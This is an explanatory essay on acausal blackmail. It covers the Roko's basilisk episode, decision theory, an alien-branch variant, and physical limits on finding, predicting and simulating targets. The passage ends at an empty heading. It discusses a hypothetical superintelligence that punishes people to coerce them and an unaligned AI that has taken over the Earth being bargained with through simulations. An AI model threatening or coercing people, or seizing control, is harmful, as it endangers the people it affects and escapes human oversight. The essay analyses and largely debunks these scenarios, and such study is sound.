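# Physical and logical limits on acausal blackmail by aliens or superintelligences

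## What acausal blackmail is and what it requires

Acausal blackmail, which some writers call acausal extortion, is a supposed threat that reaches its target without any message. The target works out by reasoning alone that some distant or future agent would punish a refusal, and complies out of fear. The idea grew out of decision theory (the study of how an agent ought to choose) and forum arguments about superintelligence (an artificial agent far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks). In these arguments, the threatener is usually a superintelligence or an alien who owns one. The target is usually a person, though Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* raises the same worry about an AI that models a distant superintelligence and gives in to its threats.

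Most of the argument has taken place on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI, whose moderators hear about once a month from a new user frightened by the idea. One moderator, Raemon (2023), tells such readers in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that these threats do not work on humans, and mentions knowing about a hundred people who take the underlying theory seriously and do not worry about extortion. This is one moderator's testimony, so the reasons not to worry have to come from the threat itself and from how many separate conditions must hold before it can influence anyone.

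### Blackmail without the letter

An ordinary blackmailer makes a demand and threatens a harm that depends on the victim's response, such as sending photographs to a newspaper unless the victim pays. Paying would be pointless if the blackmailer intended to publish the photographs anyway.

The photographer wouldn't need to send the letter if the victim already knew that the photographs existed, was sure from the photographer's habits what he would do if no money came, and knew that he was counting on this. The two still live in the same town, though, so the money can reach him and he can see whether it arrived. In the acausal case even this contact is missing, because the threatener may be too far away for any signal to cross, or may not exist yet. The target then has to infer the threat from its model of the threatener, and the threatener has to infer from its model of the target whether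 the target complied. If either model is poor, the threat has very little force.

The friendly counterpart of acausal blackmail is acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate benefit each other, each acting on a prediction of the other. LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* gives an example in which one agent values only time, another values only space, and neither knows in advance which kind of environment it will run in. If the agent that values time ends up somewhere rich in space, it can do little for itself but a lot for the other, so both do better if each is disposed to help the other in such cases. Each might predict the other by knowing its source code, by being similar to it, by simulating it, or by reasoning generally about what a capable agent with such goals would do. The trade fails if either agent predicts badly, or if the weaker agent can't offer enough to make the trade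 worthwhile for the stronger one.

Acausal blackmail replaces the benefit offered in acausal trade with a threatened harm. Two traders both gain from being easy to predict, but a blackmail target would rather the blackmailer had never modelled it, so it has good reason to be hard to predict.

### Newcomb's problem and influence without causation

Whether a threat like this makes sense even in theory depends on how agents should make decisions. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes. An open box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes when the player chooses, and the problem is whether the player should take both or only the closed one.

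Causal decision theory is the rule that an agent should choose the act with the best causal consequences. Under this rule, the player should take both boxes, because nothing the player does now can change what is in the closed box, and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever it holds.

Logical decision theory is a family of rules that includes timeless, updateless and functional decision theory. An agent following one of these rules chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The predictor made its forecast by working through the player's decision procedure, so the procedure gives the same answer in the forecast as in the player's head. A player who reasons this way takes only the closed box and usually gets the million. The predictor need not be perfect. If it is right with probability r, taking one box yields r × $1,000,000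 on average and taking both yields $1,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000,000, so taking one box is better on average when r exceeds 50.05%.

No signal runs from the choice back to the box. On the causal rule that ends the matter, and it would equally end any hope of pressing on someone whom the threatener cannot reach. On the logical rule one agent's choice can still bear on another's, provided that one of them contains a good enough model of the other. (A third school, evidential decision theory, also takes one box, on the ground that doing so is good news about the contents. Roko and his critics argued in terms of the logical family.)

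Causal and logical reasoners also choose differently in two-player games. LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk* uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Against an exact copy of itself, a causal reasoner defects and gets $1, while a logical reasoner cooperates, because the copy will do the same, and gets $10. This kind of cooperation attracts people to logical decision theory, and acausal blackmail is supposed to be an unwanted side effect.

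The theory is unfinished, which affects how far the side effect can be relied on. Under functional decision theory, an agent supposes that a mathematical function gave a different output from its actual one. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that the theory's proposers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, do not explain how to compute the probabilities of outcomes under such an impossible supposition. According to LessWrong, no one has formally shown that agents following any logical decision theory give in to blackmail. These theories allow for influence without causation, but whether a threat can work that way is a separate question.

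### Roko's post

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future agent could blackmail people who lived before it existed. LessWrong's reconstruction of the core argument involves Alice and a later agent, Bob. Bob is a program that does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice has read Bob's source code and is certain that somebody will one day run it. If Bob reasons causally, he won't punish her, because by the time he runs she has already made her choice and punishing her would waste resources. Alice can see this in his code, so she has nothing to fear. If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he can treat Alice's accurate model of him as a second copy of his own procedure. Being the sort of program that punishes then seems to affect what she does.

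Roko applied this to a proposal by Yudkowsky, the site's founder, that a safe superintelligence should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. Such an AI would have good reason to want to be built early. Roko worried that it "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but had given less than all their disposable income to reducing them. People who had thought about the argument would be the most likely targets, since they had the best chance of modelling the AI. The idea was later named Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

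Yudkowsky answered in the thread with an angry comment, then deleted the post and its discussion and banned the subject from the site for several years. The comment made the basilisk famous, but it also contained two of the main objections to it. First, he wrote that only a target who thinks about a distant blackmailer in sufficient detail could give it a motive to carry out its threat, and he doubted that anybody, including himself, knew enough to do so. Second, he wrote that the obvious policy is to accept every beneficial acausal trade and ignore every attempt at blackmail.

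After the ban, outsiders guessed at what had happened, and several of their guesses persisted. The most common is that LessWrong's users believed Roko's argument. An anonymous editor at RationalWiki, a sceptics' wiki, inferred this from Yudkowsky's reaction, and a 2014 article in Slate described the users as freaked out. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a post on LessWrong, objects that commenters promptly rejected the argument and that the Slate article does not address how many users, if any, believed it. Roko did report that one person at Yudkowsky's institute had suffered nightmares over the idea, and that remark is probably the source of later claims that a reader had a nervous breakdown.

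Another misconception is that Roko was trying to raise money. He argued that nobody should build such an AI if doing so would lead to the punishment of people who had failed to donate. When a commenter objected that such threats would sooner produce an angry mob at the institute's gates than donations, Roko replied, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Roko was arguing against P when he asserted "if P, then Q", but readers thought he was arguing for Q.

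It is harder to tell what Yudkowsky believed. He later wrote that Roko's scenario had struck him as obviously wrong, but that he deleted the post because he feared some unknown variant might work and readers had nothing to gain from seeing it. His 2010 comment fits that account only loosely, since one of its reasons for the ban is that the post might "give distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on blackmail". So he took some version of the danger seriously at the time, even if it was never Roko's. By 2014 he was arguing publicly that the basilisk does not work, partly because a threatener would much rather have the target believe the threat than spend resources carrying it out.

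Most of this history comes from LessWrong's own account of an episode that embarrassed the site, so the account deserves some caution. A copy of the original post survives on RationalWiki. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a journal article that treats such thought experiments as implicit religion, lists that copy in its references.

### The alien version

The usual answer to Roko's threat depends on the threatener being a superintelligence. A human cannot model a superintelligence closely enough for its real intentions to affect what the human does, so the superintelligence gains nothing by carrying out the threat. On 11 November 2022, a pseudonymous newcomer to LessWrong tried to get around this answer by making the threatener less intelligent (sisyphus, 2022, *Is acausal extortion possible?*).

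The scenario assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in its own branch and the branches do not communicate. In one branch, an alien controls an obedient superintelligence and has it simulate other branches. In one of the simulations, the alien notices a person who has thought of this same scenario. The alien then decides that if the person does not take some action X, the superintelligence will make a great many simulated copies of them and mistreat the copies. Each copy is a computation detailed enough that the mind in it cannot tell whether it is the copy or the original. The person therefore cannot rule out being one of the copies, which is called self-locating uncertainty, and so feels pressure to do X.

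The division of labour is fairly clever. The superintelligence does all the heavy computing, the alien decides, and the target has to model only the alien, whose mind sisyphus assumes is of manageable size. But even a small mind is hard to predict if it is unfamiliar. People predict one another fairly well because they share a biology and have spent their lives watching other people, and nobody has watched this alien. The alien's decision also depends on what it sees the target thinking. In a later comment, listed on LessWrong under *All of sisyphus's Comments + Replies*, sisyphus came close to conceding the point, saying that the target would have to simulate both the other being and that being's simulation of the target "with a certain fidelity".

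The question included answers to three objections. The first objection was that the scenario is wildly unlikely. sisyphus replied that under many-worlds it certainly happens somewhere, and that a huge number of copies could make up for the branch's low measure (its weight when assigning probabilities across branches). The second was that other aliens would want the opposite of X. sisyphus replied that capable agents tend to share certain intermediate goals, so their demands would not be random. The third was that the target could commit in advance to ignoring all such threats, even when breaking that commitment would benefit it. sisyphus replied that no human can commit with complete certainty and that some version of the target somewhere will give in, which leaves the alien a small expected gain. The first and third answers both rely on everything possible happening somewhere under many-worlds,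 but that alone doesn't establish how much weight those branches have or whether a small gain would exceed the resources the alien uses.

In one reply, Parabalt, a user who claims a background in physics, saw "some physical and logical limitations in worrying about aliens with AGI performing acausal blackmail" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, here a machine that obeys the alien). Parabalt argued that the alien physically could not learn about the target, because the traces that one branch leaves on another are far too faint for any possible computer to decode. The logical objection was that nobody can estimate how many aliens are hostile, kind or indifferent, so there is nothing to act on. Parabalt offered no calculation for either claim, and also assumed that the alien must detect traces of other branches, whereas sisyphus's alien computes those branches. Still, Parabalt was right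 to ask where exactly physics or logic would stop the threat.

### What the threat needs

For the alien's threat to work as blackmail, seven things have to hold. Roko's version needs most of them too, though some come cheaper.

1. The threatener must find the target and describe it. Roko's AI would at least live in the target's own future, where records might survive. The alien has no such records. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026) complains that nearly all writing on the subject starts with two parties who can already model each other specifically, when each can know about the other only what follows from its general picture of the universe.

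2. It must be able to afford the copies. Simulating a mind takes matter, energy and time, all of which the threatener could spend on whatever it actually wants. Roko's AI could skip this step for anyone still alive when it arrived.

3. The copies must count for the target, who has to care what happens to them or give real weight to being one. A purely causal reasoner could feel this pressure too, because if it is a copy, its own refusal brings on the punishment in the ordinary way. The alien still needs something beyond causal reasoning, since nothing it does to copies can touch the original.

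4. Each side must predict the other, well enough that what the target does depends on what the threatener would really do. Raemon puts the bar for modelling an AI in this way at something like a planet-sized brain, and says that vaguely imagining a future AI does not count.

5. The threatener must have a reason to carry the threat out. Punishment costs something, and by the time it falls due the original has already chosen. A causal reasoner would stop there. A logical one might go on, if being an agent that really punishes is what moves the target and a bluff would not do as well.

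6. The target must be one that responds. Say that compliance is worth G to the threatener and punishment costs it C, and that the policy of punishing raises the chance of compliance from p to q. Leaving aside the expense of the earlier steps, the policy pays only if (q − p) × G is greater than (1 − q) × C. For a target who would act the same way regardless, q equals p, the left side is zero, and the threatener can only lose.

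7. The target must be able to tell what the threatener demands. Rival threateners with opposite wishes make this hard, and sisyphus did not really try to meet it: the demand could be anything, down to a flavour of ice cream, because the danger supposedly lay in understanding the mechanism. Another user asked how it could be blackmail if the victim does not know what the blackmailer wants. An alien that harms copies whatever the original does gets no obedience in return for its trouble, so it has no reason of this kind to pick out people who have heard of the idea.

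## Finding a target that cannot be observed

A threatener has to know that a particular person exists before it can threaten them. The obstacles to learning this are very different for a future AI on Earth, an alien in a distant galaxy and an alien in another quantum branch.

### A future AI with records

Roko's AI could find its targets most easily, because it would arrive on the same planet as them. No law of physics would stop it from reading whatever they left behind, such as forum posts, emails and bank statements. To find out who had discussed the basilisk in 2010, it could start with the surviving copy of Roko's post.

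The records would still be patchy where it matters for blackmail, because they show what people did and wrote, while the threat depends on what people thought. A donation looks the same in a bank statement whether the donor feared a future AI or just liked the charity, and someone who read about the idea but never mentioned it leaves almost no trace of having been a target. The AI could question or scan anyone still alive, but for the dead it would have only the records, which fall far short of a copy of a mind. Even so, the difficulty of finding people gives little protection against Roko's AI, so the case against it has to rest mostly on the other conditions.

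### An alien beyond the cosmic horizon

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so light that leaves the Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. The blog Explaining Science (2021) defines the cosmic event horizon as the greatest distance from which light emitted now will ever reach an observer. This distance would be 14 billion light years if the Hubble parameter, the expansion speed per unit of distance, stayed constant. Because the parameter is slowly falling, the horizon is about 16 billion light years away. The same limit applies to light leaving the Earth, so an alien beyond the horizon will never receive any trace of what happens here today, however good its telescopes are.

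The alien might still receive old light from Earth. If its galaxy crossed the horizon three billion years ago, light that left Earth before then can keep arriving, so the alien could in principle see a young planet with microbes on it. It will never see anything that happened on Earth after that.

Light from Earth can reach an alien inside the horizon, but it takes a long time. An alien a billion light years away must wait more than a billion years for light that leaves Earth today, and that light carries very little information about what any one person is thinking. The alien is in much the same position as Roko's AI, but with far worse records.

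The horizon also depends on dark energy, the unexplained cause of the acceleration. According to *Dark Energy And The Cosmic Horizon*, a post on a personal website, the horizon stays at a fixed distance only if the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density is exactly −1. The horizon's exact position is therefore less certain than the rule that nothing travels faster than light.

### Reading another quantum branch

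Sisyphus's alien lives in another branch of the quantum world, so distance doesn't help describe it. A single particle helps show what separates branches. A particle can be in a superposition of two states, and the two parts can interfere, much as two sets of ripples reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others. This interference lets an experimenter tell that both parts are there.

Large objects lose their interference almost at once. Air molecules and photons bounce off the object, and each comes away slightly different depending on which state the object was in. Soon the two parts of the superposition differ in the states of trillions of particles, and seeing interference would require bringing all those particles back under control. Dawid and Thébault (2015) describe this process, called decoherence, as a possible foundation for the many-worlds reading, because it explains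 how branches could remain effectively independent after they fork.

The nearest thing to a proof of Parabalt's claim, that no possible computer could decode what interference remains, is a theorem about Schrödinger's cat. Aaronson, Atia and Susskind (2020), in *On the Hardness of Detecting Macroscopic Superpositions*, consider two mutually exclusive states of one system, x and y, where x fixes every atom of a live cat and y every atom of a dead one. To show that the cat is in a superposition, an experimenter must be able to distinguish these two states:

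- ψ = (x + y)/√2
- φ = (x − y)/√2

Checking whether the cat is alive can't distinguish the two states, since both give each answer half the time. Aaronson and colleagues proved that anyone with a quantum circuit that distinguishes them can build one about twice as large that swaps x and y.

For the proof, suppose that circuit A writes 0 on an output bit when it receives ψ and 1 when it receives φ. The live cat is a combination of the two, x = (ψ + φ)/√2. Running A on the live cat, reversing the sign of the part where the output bit is 1, and then running A backwards gives (ψ − φ)/√2, which equals y, the dead cat. The same steps turn the dead cat into the live one. Detecting the superposition is therefore "necromancy-hard", meaning that it is infeasible wherever reviving the dead is infeasible.

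A weaker detector gives a weaker swap. If a circuit accepts ψ more often than φ by a margin Δ, the swap built from it works with an average amplitude of Δ (the square of an amplitude is a probability). The reverse implication, from swapping to detecting, has an exception, because some pairs of states are easy to swap with a change of sign but exponentially hard to test for interference. This exception doesn't help the alien, because a detector always provides a swap.

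The same reasoning applies if whole planets replace the cat. An alien that could detect interference between its own branch and the target's could also turn one branch into the other, including every atom and every photon that has already escaped into space. An alien with that much control over the target's world would not need acausal threats.

The theorem shows only that detection is hard if swapping is hard, and it sets no minimum number of operations for two real branches. For almost any two states chosen at random, the circuit that turns one into the other grows exponentially with the size of the system. But two branches of one history are not random, and someone outside both could in principle run the history back to the fork, change the outcome and run it forward again, in roughly twice as many steps as the history itself. The hard part is controlling every particle, which is more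 a thermodynamic problem than a computational one. Aaronson and colleagues note that if the swap is hard only for thermodynamic reasons, so is the detection. The theorem therefore supports Parabalt's conclusion that the alien can't do it, but not the claim about the limits of computation.

The theorem is also about detecting interference, which reveals much less than reading what another branch contains. An alien that ran the test successfully would learn the relative sign of the two parts, but not who lives in either. In an earlier essay, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) points out that an interference experiment on a mind has to destroy the mind's memories of what happened during it. Any memory that remains at the end could have been predicted, at least as a probability, before the experiment began. So even an alien that managed the experiment would learn nothing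 about the target that it couldn't have calculated without it.

Another line of work estimates how large the measuring device would have to be. To measure the sign between two parts of a superposition, a device needs a reference, which is itself a quantum object of limited size. Skotiniotis, Dür and Sekatski (2017), in *Macroscopic superpositions require tremendous measurement devices*, calculate that the device must be quadratically larger than the superposition, so a superposed cat would need a device the size of the Earth. By the same rule, a superposed Earth of about 10^50 atoms would need a device of some 10^100 particles, but the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. The rule does not cover superpositions that involve only the relations between parts of a system, so it does not rule out all such measurements.

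Aaronson also speculates that decoherence becomes irreversible in principle once light carrying a record of an event is on its way to the cosmic horizon, because nobody could then gather that light to undo the record. He notes that a perfect mirror around the solar system would prevent this.

### Computing the target instead

Sisyphus's alien relies on computations of other branches instead of observing them, and an alien beyond the cosmic horizon could do the same. Horizons and decoherence put firm limits on observation, but they don't prevent calculation.

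The calculation produces far too many possible histories. Physical law doesn't determine which outcome of a chance event the target's branch contains, so the computer has to follow every outcome or pick some at random. Random picks give typical civilisations rather than a chosen one.

Some rough arithmetic, which comes from no published source, shows how quickly the problem grows. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. To single out one of 8 billion people takes about 33 bits, because 2^33 is about 8.6 billion. That is very little information, but it assumes that the alien already has the right Earth with the right people on it. If the history leading to that Earth contains k unpredictable events with even odds, a random sample matches all of them about once in 2^k tries. Suppose that one sample costs 10^33 operations, roughly the price of simulating the minds of all past humans,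 and that the observable universe could have performed at most 10^120 operations. The search exceeds that ceiling when

2^k × 10^33 > 10^120, which means k > 87 / log₁₀ 2 ≈ 289.

So about 290 coin tosses are enough to put the target out of reach, and three generations of one family involve more than that. Each parent passes on one chromosome from each of 23 pairs, so a child's chromosomes depend on 46 two-way choices. For the target, two parents and four grandparents, the total is 322 choices, even if everything else in history comes out right.

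The alien's odds improve if many chance events don't matter or if a near match is good enough. A quantum computer could also search faster, needing only about the square root of the number of tries, which raises the limit from about 290 events to about 580. But that kind of search works only if the alien can test whether a candidate is the target. Steering the simulation to the right outcome at each event could cut the number of tries far more, but the alien would need a list of those outcomes, which it could get only by observing the target's branch.

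Under many-worlds, every person in the alien's samples has a real counterpart in some branch, so the alien is always threatening someone real. But it can't choose whom it threatens, and a given person's chance of being the counterpart in any one sample is about 1 in 2^k.

### Threatening a kind of mind

Writers on acausal trade have debated the same problem with rewards instead of threats. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes that if humanity builds a safe superintelligence and spreads through space, it should simulate many societies that are about to build AI. Any simulated AI that takes over and leaves the humans unharmed would receive ten real planets. In a branch where an AI really had taken over the Earth, the AI couldn't rule out being in one of these simulations, so it might spare humanity in the hope of the reward. Like the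 alien, the humans running the simulations want to influence someone in a branch they can't see.

Nate Soares, who co-proposed functional decision theory, objected that the surviving benefactors wouldn't know which AI to pay. As Matolcsi reports it, one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the benefactors would struggle to find out which one had killed the people in other branches. Soares asked whether they could work out "who's who" from a distance without simulating much of the quantum multiverse from the big bang onwards. In his view, the amount they could offer any particular AI falls exponentially with the number of bits they remain unsure of.

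He compared the task to reconstructing a gas that started in one corner of a chamber and has since spread out. It is easy to write down a plausible arrangement of the molecules as they are now, but running the physics backwards from that arrangement would almost certainly not return the gas to the corner. Likewise, a plausible civilisation is easy to invent, but it is almost certainly not one that grew out of the big bang with any appreciable weight.

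Matolcsi answered that the benefactors don't need to identify the real AI. Suppose there are only two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants corkscrews. One is in a simulation, and neither knows which. An AI that gives up a planet loses that planet if it is real, but gets ten if it is simulated. Matolcsi expects both to give up a planet, although neither is a copy of the other.

Soares thought the example cheated by allowing only two AIs. If the simulators could have picked any of 2^N AIs, each AI should think it exponentially unlikely that they picked one exactly like it. Matolcsi replied that the AI knows no better than the simulators which details are typical of real branches, so its own details are no evidence that it is real. If half of all civilisations succeed and each success runs two simulations of a failure, an AI that knows only this should think it has a two-thirds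 chance of being simulated. Neither persuaded the other.

Matolcsi has the better argument on the narrow point about copies, because a person or an AI can be unsure whether they are in a simulation even if no exact duplicate of them exists. But he concedes that his scheme fails if the AI is much better than the simulators at judging what real worlds look like.

An alien blackmailer could use the same method by simulating many people of the sort who think about acausal blackmail and punishing those who refuse, whether or not any of them matched a particular person on Earth. It would no longer need to get hundreds of chance events right, and no physical limit on finding people rules this out.

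But the threat has become much less personal. The alien punishes simulated people for their own refusals, and it never learns what any particular person on Earth did. It gains only if the real members of the group tend to decide as the simulated ones do. People who have read about acausal blackmail react differently to it. The idea worried sisyphus, but not Raemon's acquaintances. The alien could choose a narrower group whose members think more alike, but each further bit of description halves the number of samples that qualify, so the alien would again have to search through more samples.

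### Copying a particular brain

A threatener that has found its target may still be unable to copy or predict that person exactly. Aaronson asks whether quantum mechanics imposes this limit even on a machine that can examine the target directly. He starts from the no-cloning theorem, under which no physical process can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state.

A single qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, shows why. Its state is α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are the amplitudes of the two possible readings. A cloning machine would have to turn this qubit and a blank one into a pair with the amplitudes α², αβ, αβ and β². Every quantum process is linear in α and β, but these products are quadratic, so the machine can't exist. Measuring the qubit first doesn't help, because a measurement yields one bit and destroys the rest of the information.

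This matters for blackmail only if human choices depend on such fine details. Aaronson describes one way they might. A neuron fires when its incoming signals pass a threshold, so a microscopic disturbance could determine whether a neuron near that threshold fires, and the effect could spread through the brain. Some of these disturbances might go back to details of the early universe that nobody could know or even assign probabilities to. Some human decisions would then be unpredictable to any machine. Aaronson remains sceptical of this picture and regards the predictability of brains as an open scientific question. He raises the possibility that everything relevant to thought happens on a scale far larger than the one where no-cloning matters, in which case a scanner could record all of it without damage.

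A blackmailer may not need an exact copy of its target. Aaronson admits that people are often easy to predict, and mentions that a crude program he wrote guessed which of two keys a user would press next about 70% of the time. But he argues that a machine could predict what people will order for dinner and still miss the decisions that change their lives. Giving in to a blackmailer might be one of those decisions. Even so, a blackmailer, like the predictor in Newcomb's problem, doesn't have to be right every time, and can tolerate mistakes if compliance is valuable enough. The no-cloning theorem would therefore be weak protection against a future AI that had decades of someone's messages to study.

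Even a rough prediction of an individual's behavior requires data about that individual. Aaronson's program used the user's earlier key presses. The alien has no such data, so it can estimate only how people of a certain kind tend to behave. It cannot do better because it has no record of all the chance events behind a person's existence, not because of the no-cloning theorem. That theorem forbids copying an unknown state, but anyone who knows how a state was prepared can prepare it again, and for a person the preparation includes those chance events.

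## What simulated copies cost and how much they count

An alien that can't find a particular person could still simulate many people of the right kind and punish those who refuse its demands. The pressure this puts on real people depends on how much energy and time the simulations take, and on how seriously a real person should take the chance of being one of the copies. The energy and time are easier to work out, because physics sets a minimum energy for some kinds of computing and a maximum speed for all kinds.

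### What physics charges for computing

The minimum energy applies to losing information. As the physicist Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, tells the story, John von Neumann guessed in the 1950s that every logical operation must give off heat. Rolf Landauer showed that only some must. The operation NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who has the output can recover the input, and in principle it needs to give off no heat at all. Resetting a bit to 0 wipes out whatever the bit held before. That information has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules. For each bit lost, the heat is at least

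E = k_B × T × ln 2,

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10^−21 joules. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can run on reversible operations alone, so Landauer's limit is a charge for throwing information away, and a careful designer can avoid much of it.

The speed limit has no such exception. A physical system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a state that a measurement can reliably tell from the old one (ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10^−34 joule seconds). A logical operation is a change of this kind, so a computer with energy E can perform at most

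2E / πħ operations per second.

Splitting the energy among many small processors doesn't raise the total speed, because each processor then runs more slowly. A kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², about 9 × 10^16 joules, which limits it to 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Real laptops are far slower, because almost all their energy is in the mass of their particles and they use billions of electrons to store a single bit. Lloyd doesn't claim that anyone will ever reach the limit, and *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers it by a factor of about a thousand for a computer that does many operations in parallel and about a billion for one that does them one at a time.

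Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applied the same formula to the observable universe and calculated that all its matter could have performed at most about 10^120 operations on about 10^90 bits since the big bang. This is the limit that made the search for one particular history infeasible.

### The price of a lifetime

The philosopher Nick Bostrom needed to know what a simulated mind costs for his argument that people may already be living in a simulation. His *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2003) gives two estimates for the human brain. One scales up from a well-understood piece of the retina and comes to 10^14 operations a second. The other multiplies the number of synapses by how often they fire and comes to between 10^16 and 10^17. Taking 10^16, a life of 80 years costs

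10^16 × 80 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

For all of human history, Bostrom's figure is 10^33 to 10^36 operations, as the popular-science site Big Think reports it. (A hundred billion people living fifty years each would come to roughly ten times that on his own figures for the brain, but nothing here turns on a factor of ten.)

Bostrom compares these computing requirements with the capacity of machines that nobody has built but that known physics seems to allow. A design by the engineer Eric Drexler, the size of a sugar cube without its cooling and power supply, would carry out 10^21 instructions a second, enough for 100,000 minds. A computer with the mass of a large planet might manage 10^42. It could run 10^26 minds at once, or simulate the whole mental history of humanity in a millionth of a second. Lloyd's formula would allow the mass of the Earth some 3 × 10^75 operations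 a second, far more than the estimate for the planet-sized computer. Bostrom trusts such lower estimates more than any upper bound, since undiscovered physics might loosen the known limits.

Simulating a life also takes little energy. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, a whole lifetime would use 72,000 joules, which a living brain uses in an hour at about 20 watts. This figure is probably too low, because Bostrom's operations resemble the steps of an ordinary processor, and Lloyd allows 100,000 elementary logical operations for every tick of a processor's clock. Multiplying by 100,000 gives about 7 × 10^9 joules, a seventh of what a living brain uses in 80 years.

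Landauer's limit constrains the planet-sized machine more, because the heat has to escape. Suppose the machine erases 10^42 bits a second and is the size of the Earth. Its surface would have to be at about 6,900 kelvin, hotter than the Sun's, to radiate the heat away. The alien could spread the machine over some 12,000 times the Earth's surface area and run it at room temperature, or use reversible operations. Both are serious engineering problems, but an obedient superintelligence might be able to solve them.

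### Minds or atoms

Simulating minds takes relatively little computation only because the simulation leaves out almost everything else. A simulation of the whole Earth in full physical detail would have to reproduce whatever its particles do. Lloyd points out that his limits on computation also apply to simulation, since a quantum computer needs at least as many operations to simulate the entire universe accurately as the universe itself has performed. Applied to the Earth, his formula gives up to 3 × 10^75 operations a second, while simulating the minds of all 8 billion people now alive would take 8 × 10^25. The first figure is about 4 × 10^49 times the second, although much of the difference comes from energy inside atomic nuclei that doesn't affect people's daily lives.

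In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) estimated the energy needed to simulate the visible universe, the Earth alone, and the Earth at the lowest resolution consistent with observations of high-energy neutrinos. He concluded that no universe with our physics could run any of these simulations.

Bostrom suggests that a simulation could avoid computing demands like these by leaving out microscopic detail until it is needed. The computer would keep track of what the simulated people believe, fill in a detail when somebody looks, and edit out its mistakes. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder doubts that this can work. *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) reports her objection that no one has explained how a program could recognise a conscious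 observer, work out what that observer is about to examine, and fill it in without an inconsistency showing. Small-scale physics also affects large-scale events. Climate models can't resolve anything smaller than some tens of kilometres, so their builders have to approximate the missing physics, and they can tell that the approximations work only by checking them against real weather.

These are good objections to the idea that all of physics, including centuries of precise measurements, is faked with little computing power, but a blackmailer needs to fake far less. Its copy only has to be unable to tell itself from the original while it thinks about a threat, perhaps for an hour in an ordinary room, and very few people would spend that hour making precise physical measurements. If the copy notices something odd, the computer can run the hour again. One commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle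 an unaligned AI into sparing your life* makes the same point about a young AI, which a short simulation with little detail might fool.

So the computation needed per copy belongs near Bostrom's end of the range, except that someone first has to supply the mind being copied. Sisyphus's alien finds people by simulating other branches until they turn up, and a history that produces a realistic person on its own requires simulating far more physics than a room does. The alien has to do this only once for each person, and after that each copy takes little computation.

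### What the alien gives up

Capacity hardly limits a threatener with a planet-sized computer. Simulating a million copies of one person, each living for 80 years, would take the computer 25 trillionths of a second. The threatener is limited more by having to give up other uses of the same computing.

Part of that cost falls due even if the threat succeeds. A person who is still deciding cannot be a copy whose life begins after the refusal, so copies that the alien makes only as a punishment give no one a reason to wonder whether they are a copy now. To create that doubt, the alien has to run the copies through the decision itself. Write R for the cost of doing so. The earlier condition, with G for the value of compliance, C for the cost of punishment, and p and q for the chances of compliance without and with the threat, then becomes

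(q − p) × G > R + (1 − q) × C.

A threatener that only pretended to run copies would save R as well as C.

On the left side, G is zero for an alien that cares only about its own branch, because it gains nothing from a choice that someone makes in another. Copies are then not worth running, however few resources they use. The alien has to care about places it will never see, and it has to value the target's action X there more than anything it could do with R and C at home. This rules out a pointless X such as sisyphus's flavour of ice cream. It would not stop a rich alien that badly wanted something a human could really do, because an hour of simulated thought takes so few resources. Opportunity cost therefore limits what is worth demanding more than it limits the number of copies.

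### Being one of the copies

Suppose a person deciding whether to do X has N simulated copies who face the same choice, and none of them can be sure whether they are the original or a copy. Bostrom applies what he calls a bland indifference principle, under which each observer should assign the same probability to being any one of them if nothing distinguishes the simulated observers from the real ones. The chance of being a copy is then N/(N + 1), or 99.9% with 1,000 copies.

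If each copy counts for only a fraction w of the original, the chance becomes

wN / (1 + wN).

Most disagreement about copies is about w. The person is almost certainly a copy if w × N is far above 1, and almost certainly the original if it is far below 1.

This reasoning gets a grip only on someone who cares about what happens to them personally, or about the copies. An AI that just wants as many paperclips as possible doesn't mind which of its instances it is. Soares objected that the number of simulations in Matolcsi's scheme would make no difference to such an AI. Matolcsi agreed that for an AI of this kind, a million simulations that each pay ten planets are worth the same as one that pays ten million. He kept the large number for AIs that reason more as people do and would be swayed by the odds of being simulated. (Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano have discussed the same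 doubt in AI systems.)

It is also unsettled whether copies would have experiences. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) consider the possibility that consciousness takes a lot of computation to simulate and has little practical use. The most common simulations would then be those that need the least computation and contain no conscious beings, so a person's own experience would be evidence of being real. They also allow that consciousness may arise automatically from the computation, in which case having experiences would not be evidence of being real.

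### "It certainly happens somewhere"

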